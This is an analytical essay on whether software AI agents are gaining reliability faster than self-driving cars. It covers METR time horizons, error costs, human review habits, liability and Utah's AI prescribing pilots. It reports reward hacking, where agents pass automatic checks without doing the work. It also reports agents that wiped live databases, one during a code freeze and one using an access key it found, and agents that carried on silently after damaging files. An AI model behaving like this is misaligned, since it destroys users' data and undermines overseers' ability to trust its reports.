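METR's researchers warned that owners may turn on Tesla's self-driving system only where they expect it to work. They saw a bigger problem in the fact that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but didn't publish the data they needed. Owners may also take over because the car is hesitating or in the wrong lane, so a disengagement isn't necessarily a dangerous failure.

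Tesla's figures were also the only ones in the study that came from actual use; the others came from tests. Tests are easy to run and score, which makes it easier to train models to do well on them, and METR expected all of its tests to be easier than real work in the same field. The difference between use and testing may therefore explain some of the gap between Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year and the several doublings a year for software.

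### Can the test still measure the newest models?

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

In spring 2026, METR's test was barely hard enough to measure the strongest models. METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails plenty of the tasks, and just 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version took eight hours or more. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described that version as "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely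 noisy, we really mean it," her colleague David Rein wrote, according to Understanding AI. In May, METR began labeling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The longer tasks let METR measure the newest models again, but less directly than before, because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

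Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

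Tenfold increases in the time horizon aren't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some earlier progress look faster than it was, but the best models passed 30 minutes well before 2026.

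### Why half the time isn't good enough

Someone who gives an agent ten tasks at its 50% horizon should expect about five failures, and has to check all ten results if the failures aren't obvious. At a 99% success rate, about one task in a hundred would fail, which would be rare enough for some kinds of work to leave the agent unsupervised.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that a simple model could convert one success rate into another. It treats a long task as a chain of steps that all have to go right, with the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. This is the assumption METR made for Tesla. If the rate of fatal mistakes is λ, then:

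chance of success = e^(−λ*t*)

At the 50% horizon *h*, e^(−λ*h*) = 0.5, so λ = ln 2 ÷ *h*. The longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is then:

*t* = *h* × ln(1/*p*) ÷ ln 2

For a 16-hour horizon (960 minutes) and 99% success, this gives 960 × 0.01005 ÷ 0.693, or about 14 minutes. The table compares Ord's model with METR's curve at its typical slope of 0.6.

| Success rate | Longest task, Ord's model | Longest task, METR's curve |
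|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 20 seconds |

The available measurements suggest that Ord's model overestimates the 80% horizon. In the spring, METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. From that 50% horizon, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. One possible explanation, raised in *METR Time Horizons*, is that noise inflated the recent 50% estimates. If the true 50% horizon was five hours, at the bottom of METR's range, the model would predict an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours, close to METR's estimate of 1.5.

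Success may also fall off faster than in Ord's model, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks are beyond the agent, so giving it shorter tasks doesn't remove every failure.

Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR says that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could make the result invalid. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any task length. The bottom rows of the table are therefore extrapolations, but under either model, an agent that can sometimes complete two days' work is reliable only on tasks that take minutes.

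### Do retries and automatic checks help?

A software agent can often retry a failed task, unlike a car that has crashed at a junction. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and a perfect check identified the successes, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time.

In practice, an agent's repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six attempts. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that GPT-5 always fails, so even unlimited attempts and a perfect way to check the results would raise its success rate only to about 67%.

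The same pattern helps anyone who can predict which tasks an agent always completes, because they could use it only for those, much as Waymo restricts where its cars drive. But six successes in six attempts, like a short test drive, are weak evidence that an agent always completes a task, since it could still fail up to about 39% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, measured consistency separately from average success. It also tested whether agents coped with small changes to a task and whether their failures were predictable. The researchers found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Developers have since replaced the models they tested, so the paper is better evidence that reliability can lag behind ability than of how reliable agents are now.

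Automatic checks can improve reliability more than retries alone. Suppose an agent gets 80% of attempts right, and a check passes every correct result and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until a result passes, 97.6% of accepted results will be correct (0.80 ÷ 0.82). Programmers can use software tests as such checks, which is probably one reason agents became useful in programming first.

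Agents can also pass a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that an automatic check had initially scored as successes.

### Results on real work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

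Few tests of real work have shown faster progress. But the failure rate has fallen only from 97.5% to 58.7%, and it would have to fall to 10% to reach 90% reliability, the first nine in Karpathy's "march of nines".

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates published by OpenAI of how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help.

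| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, similar to the pace in software tests. But in the same fit, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table.

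In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar argument using OpenAI's and Google's data. Faisal reports adjusted 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Those extrapolations convert a general index of AI ability into time horizons, so the exact ratios depend on how well the conversion works, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

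The companies' data may also make agents look worse than they are. Staff probably assign harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, and some of those tasks may be impossible. People may also intervene because they have changed their minds. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, so success rates that include tasks where a person helped would greatly overstate what agents do alone.

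Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Work that requires judgement is even harder. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

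### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents were about a decade away from working well enough to hire like an employee or an intern. He was answering people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. He said the agents of the time lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people taught them. He thought all these problems could be solved, but his years in self-driving had taught him to expect slow progress.

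He changed his mind about programming within months. In January 2026 he described moving from writing most of his code by hand to having agents write most of it, and in February he wrote that coding agents had basically only started working in December. But he warned that they made subtle conceptual errors, like a hasty junior programmer, and recommended watching them closely.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. An agent that writes most of a programmer's code while the programmer watches is like a very useful driver-assistance system. The employee Karpathy described in October would also have to work without supervision, in many kinds of job. But he clearly didn't expect such a coding agent within two months, so his forecast was too pessimistic about the part that can be checked so far.

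### Are agents climbing the nines faster than cars did?

On tests, software agents are probably gaining reliability faster than self-driving cars have. In Ord's model, an agent with a time horizon ten times longer fails about a tenth as often on a short task of fixed length, which adds one nine of reliability. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that takes a year. Karpathy recalls Tesla gaining two or three nines in five years, or roughly one every two years, while METR's estimate from Tesla's customers implies one every five and a half years.

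The calculation assumes that reliability on short tasks improves in step with the 50% horizon. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. However, OpenAI's figures from real work show rapid progress at 50% reliability but little at 80%, although they cover only seven months at one company.

Agents have also needed far less reliability than cars to become useful. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles, or every eight hours at 25 miles an hour. If each stop counts as a failure, as Tesla's disengagements did in METR's analysis, the cars have a 50% horizon of about five and a half hours, shorter than GPT-6 Astra's on METR's tasks. If only injury crashes count, which happen about once every 1.5 million miles, the horizon is nearly 42,000 hours, or about 20 working years.

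Waymo could remove the driver because the second number was so high and because its cars can usually stop safely and wait for help. Programmers could read an agent's code and reject it, so they began to rely on agents that failed a large share of long tasks. Most of the commercial success of agents so far therefore comes from lower reliability requirements. Agents have improved faster than cars did, but on long tasks in real work they have mostly gone from nearly always failing to succeeding about half the time, a stage cars had passed before anyone considered removing the driver.

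## Are software agents' errors cheaper and easier to undo?

A software agent can be far less reliable than a driverless car and still be worth using, provided its mistakes are cheap. On average, a firm gains by letting an agent act alone if:

failure rate × average cost of a failure < saving per task

Suppose an agent saves $20 on each task and fails on 2% of them. If a failure costs $200, the firm loses an average of $4 a task, so the agent is worth using. If a failure costs $50,000, the average loss is $1,000 a task, and the firm should let the agent act alone only if it fails less than 0.04% of the time (20 ÷ 50,000). Reducing the failure rate from 2% to 0.04% is a fiftyfold cut, or about 1.7 more of Karpathy's nines.

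The average cost is hard to estimate when a few failures are far worse than the rest. Suppose 999 failures in every 1,000 cost $10 and the other one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010, so at a 2% failure rate the firm loses $20.20 a task, slightly more than it saves. But a firm that tried the agent on 1,000 tasks would see about 20 failures and have only a 2% chance of seeing a $1 million one. It would probably conclude that failures cost $10. The rule also ignores losses that fall on other people, and a single huge loss can bankrupt a small firm even if the agent saves money on average.

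### What makes an error cheap?

How serious an error is depends on how much damage it does, how soon someone notices, whether anyone can repair it, and whether many copies of the agent share the same flaw. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Task | Size of loss | Time to notice | Can anyone repair it? | Does one flaw repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letter | Minutes of rewriting | Minutes, if someone reads it | Yes | Yes, but each reader can catch it |
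| Code change under test | Small before release, possibly large after | Minutes if a test covers it, otherwise perhaps months | The code, yes; data it has damaged, not always | Yes, for everyone who uses the program |
| Database command | Up to all of a firm's records | Seconds to weeks | Only with a good backup | Yes, wherever agents have similar access |
| Bank transfer | Up to the balance of the account | Hours to weeks | Only if the money comes back | Yes, one kind of false invoice could fool every copy |
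| Medical prescription | Up to a patient's life | Days, or never | The prescription, yes; the harm, often not | Yes, the same wrong dose for many patients |

Copies of an agent share a model, just as Waymo's cars share their software, so one misunderstood tax rule could cause mistakes at thousands of firms in the same week.

A firm can change most of these ratings. A draft that goes out automatically is no longer easy to correct, and a bank transfer becomes much safer if the bank holds it for a day.

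### The case that software is forgiving

Programmers had good ways to limit mistakes long before AI. Version control stores earlier versions of a program, so programmers can reverse a bad change. Automatic tests run before a release, and backups preserve the data. Companies also release changes in stages, starting with a small share of customers. If releasing a faulty change to everyone would cost $50,000, trying it on 1% of customers first might limit the loss to $500. The firm in the earlier example could then tolerate a failure rate of 4% instead of 0.04%, as long as someone notices the fault at the first stage.

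Tests catch some mistakes before they enter a program's version history. *Between the Commits* (2026), a small case study of a program written entirely by AI, examined 105 occasions when the AI generated code. The tests passed on 90. On four (3.8%), they exposed a fault in the code, and the remaining failures came from faulty or outdated tests. Tests detect only the faults they check for, so the code may have been faulty on more than four occasions.

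Most of what agents do also seems reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. However, nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are easiest to undo, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls. The risk also grows with the length of the task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Many of those actions would be intended, such as emailing a customer, but the agent couldn't undo them if it made a mistake.

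The most detailed evidence on how often code changes are reversed comes from a software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes each developer submitted roughly doubled, reaching the target in the tenth month. By then the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

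That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a steady share of a growing total still means more reversals. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reversals rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has found, and people at the company were checking less. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic AI review covered most of the gap.

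Reversals don't measure inefficiency either, because people seldom undo a change for running a little slowly. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, studied a year of code changes at a large technology company. In the programming language C++, AI-written code copied data or set aside memory wastefully more often than human-written code. They link such problems to extra work for reviewers and a 5% to 8% increase in computing use.

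The flat reversal rate at He's company may not hold elsewhere. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that reversal rates differ between agents, and that one agent's changes were reversed 34% more often than human changes. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents in live software per merged change more than tripled in data from 22,000 developers. Faros AI sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its result is compatible with a flat reversal rate, because a team may fix an incident with a new change instead of reversing the old one.

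The quality of a firm's safeguards probably explains some of the disagreement. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers in which greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but less stable software. It argues that more changes cause instability where testing, version control and feedback are weak.

### What agents have destroyed, and what people recovered

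Karpathy told Patel that a mistake in serious software can do more harm than a driving mistake, since it is "almost unbounded how terrible something could be". His example was a flaw that leaks the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let AI write a program and pay little attention to the code, because less is usually at stake.

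Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A coding agent that works without a break would do a comparable amount of work much sooner, so even a very low failure rate could produce serious mistakes quite often. Karpathy is right about the worst case, but the firm's decision depends on the average cost, and he did not estimate how often disasters happen.

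Several agents have already deleted important data. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent produced a message that a rollback wouldn't work, but the user recovered the data manually. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones.

In April 2026 another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The agent had found an access key on a developer's machine. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, already allowed 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but those made through its programming interface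 took effect immediately. Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Some people did not get all their data back after an agent's error. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent confused a live database with a test one, and backups restored only part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a season that then couldn't air. Agents can do serious damage even on trivial tasks, as in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, where the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes.

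Permanent losses are common among the cases people report. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and examined the consequences of 207 of them. Where they could tell what happened afterwards, 31% of cases were easy to undo, 29% took a lot of work to undo, and 40% were at least partly permanent. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but they usually had to notice it themselves, because in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

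The recovery tools in agent software have a poor record too. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, found 128 public reports of people using them on real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Commands that undo the agent's work succeeded fully in one of 15 reports. In one failure, the command removed the user's unsaved work along with an agent's bad edit. Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it. None of the 38 products in practical use had a tool for reversing an agent's actions in someone else's system, such as an order placed with a supplier.

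These percentages are not failure rates, because people rarely file a report when an undo command works. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It catalogues 487 agent-related events, including 92 in which something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. Harmless mistakes seldom become public, so this doesn't mean that 95% of agents' mistakes are harmful. Waymo's 183 injury crashes can be converted to a rate because the company also publishes its mileage, but the registry has no equivalent count of the tasks that agents completed safely.

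The incidents show that a missing safeguard can turn a small mistake into a large loss, and some of those safeguards are easy to add. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its programming interface. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden, damaging side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the file system as without it.

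Engineers can add an undo period to some software actions, but not to a collision. An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends, and it can't make a leaked password secret again.

### Do costly errors also slow learning?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when errors have serious consequences, they slow down a technology's development as well as its use. They compare driving with chess, which the program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Losing a game did no harm, so AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers could run, and it became better than any human within hours.

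Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and engineers used the better data from those drives to improve the software again. But safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last, and the process took more than two decades. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix, for example, grew about 280-fold between 2020 and 2024. A chess program's developers could increase its practice games by the same factor in a day by renting more computers.

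Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limit applies to software agents, though less severely. Booking travel or answering customers is much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still too expensive for a firm to let an agent learn by trial and error on real customers. They add that much of what workers know isn't written down, and that firms may not want to share their data with AI companies. An agent may therefore have to learn some jobs separately in each organisation.

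The argument is strongest for tasks that can't be simulated exactly or whose results a computer can't check. AlphaZero faced neither problem. The rules of chess are complete, so it could practise on an exact copy of the game, and a computer could tell who had won.

| Task | Safe place to practise | Can a computer judge the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | A sandbox | Mostly, with good tests |
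| Running cloud services | An emulator | Partly: whether the service works, but not whether the design is wise |
| Bookkeeping | Copies of old accounts | Partly: whether the totals match, but not whether an expense was genuine |
| Customer service | Conversations with simulated customers | Rarely |
| Prescribing | Past patient records | Rarely, since they don't show what another treatment would have done |

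Programming comes closest to chess, but developers are also building practice areas for other work. In November 2026 Amazon released a program that imitates its cloud services on a user's own computer. Agents wrote all of its code, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg 2026). An agent could delete a simulated database in this program a thousand times without harming anyone, although it would also learn from any places where the imitation is inaccurate.

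Practising in simulation isn't enough if the simulation leaves out the hard part of the task. Driving simulators struggle to imitate other road users, and a simulated customer may likewise accept an answer that would infuriate a real one.

An automatic check can also be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. An agent trained against such a check could practise millions of times without learning to recognise sepsis early.

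Agents can still learn from people's corrections in work that computers can't simulate or judge well. A firm might let an agent propose refunds, have staff approve or change them, and use the changes as training data. This limits the harm from mistakes, but the agent gains experience only as fast as people can check its work.

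## Do supervision, liability, regulation and distrust already slow software agents?

Protesters in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy asked, "What is the equivalent of people putting a cone on a Waymo?" He expected software agents to face similar resistance, along with questions about law, insurance and hidden human helpers. He gave no examples, but by late 2026 there are several.

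### Do people read what they approve?

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Because the agent waits for an answer, supervising it should be much easier than a safety driver's job, but most people seem to approve commands without reading them closely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment and at some point received a permission request showing a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

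Programmers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were, because the testers had no work to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% also fits what Bainbridge wrote about people who watch machines that seldom fail.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 137 of the 143 that people caught. Using both would have stopped 943, only six more than the automatic check alone, and missed the other 110.

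In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions for individual and team customers, so that the automatic check reviews actions and users no longer have to approve each one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer this, because customers can leave an agent working for longer. But many users had already stopped approving every command. In June about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

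Users pay more attention when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than catching a mistake. Still, users can judge a plan because they know what they wanted, and they only have to review one plan instead of, say, fifty separate actions.

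### What happens as reviewers gain experience?

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of the same coding agent. New users let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

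Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Safety drivers have roughly the same job, and people do it badly. The rise in interruptions shows that some experienced users are still watching, but the study doesn't show how many mistakes they miss.

Programmers usually have a second chance to catch errors, when a colleague reviews the finished change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects during 2025. They approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth, when they also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code.

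Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would make higher approval sensible. They think habit is the more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults. They also approve 42% of the time, so they are not approving everything automatically.

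Reviewers' workload is the more obvious problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, and reviewers approved most of the extra changes without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

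Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Those who used AI to help review code had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. People with the most to review may be the most likely to try AI, so this doesn't prove that it is useless for reviewing. Of those asked how their reviews had changed, 71% said they now focused more on things such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

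Organisations disagree about whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review. The guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, require human review of every change.

Supervision has therefore delayed individual pieces of software, but mostly companies have changed how they supervise it. When Google saw its employees napping in its automated cars, it abandoned the product. Software companies found that people were approving commands without reading them, but kept the product and gave much of the checking to another program. They could do so because most bad commands do far less harm than a crash.

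### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

The best-known ruling concerns a simple chatbot. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

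The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it follows the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells its customers. A company that deploys an agent should expect to pay for the agent's mistakes. It may be able to recover the money from the agent's developer, depending on their contract, but developers' standard terms usually limit how much they owe.

Few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so a company could make thousands of such mistakes and pay for only a handful.

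The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will help people harmed by agents less than people hit by cars. They cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or damage to business data, which are the harms an office agent is most likely to cause. If an agent pays a false invoice or wipes a firm's customer records, the firm still has to rely on its contract.

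Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, their central allegation was that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, especially for children. These cases are about conversations rather than agents that act, but a large judgment could make developers more cautious with both.

Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks, while specialist firms have begun to sell cover for AI errors. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Insurers worry that one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once, the same problem that makes robotaxi fleets hard to price. The Canadian company Armilla launched a policy for AI errors with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence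 Underwriting Company tests agents against its own standard before it insures them.

An insurer's refusal to cover a software agent matters less than a refusal to cover a driverless car. California requires driverless-car companies to show that they can pay damages, but most firms can deploy an agent without insurance. Liability and insurance may have made some firms hesitate privately, but they have had no visible effect on which agents developers release.

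### Does anyone need permission to release an agent?

A company needs no permit to release an agent that writes code, books travel or answers customers. Laws in California (in force since January 2026) and New York (taking effect in January 2027) require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not require them to wait for approval.

The federal government came closer to a permit system in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require licensing, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare argued in October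 that the result was licensing in practice.

This is the clearest case of a regulator delaying software agents, because any agent built on the withdrawn models had to switch to another one. But 19 days is short compared with the months that robotaxi companies have waited for a single approval in California. The order also restricted specific models, not types of work, so a firm that wanted an agent for bookkeeping could use a different model the same day.

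Rules matter much more in work that already required permission. In the essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list they helped compile of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that will arise, and say that regulation often enforces this limit. They also accept that some rules may be too burdensome.

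Professional licences create a similar barrier. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Utah is letting AI into a licensed profession gradually.

### How does Utah remove the physician?

Utah law normally requires a licensed professional to prescribe medicine. Since 2024, a state office has been able to relax such rules for one named company and one set of tasks, if the regulator for that profession agrees. A pilot lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it twice.

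The first medical pilot went to Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances such as opioids. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had heard about the January agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

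The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight, which could happen only in later phases. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board and asked for "substantive, not symbolic" oversight.

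The state later made the rules stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally ask to leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines. Under the old rule, hundreds of renewals of one common drug could have moved another drug out of the first phase when the AI had hardly handled it, much as easy miles can make a self-driving car look ready for hard ones. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including a treatment for irregular heartbeat.

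In October, Utah added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

One of the new pilots, run by Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals by having an AI diagnose acne and write the first prescription, starting at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. The state office describes such pilots somewhat differently.

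| Stage | Nolla's pilot, according to Bruce | The state office's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly, after the AI has matched them at least 95% of the time and missed no case it had to refer |
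| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

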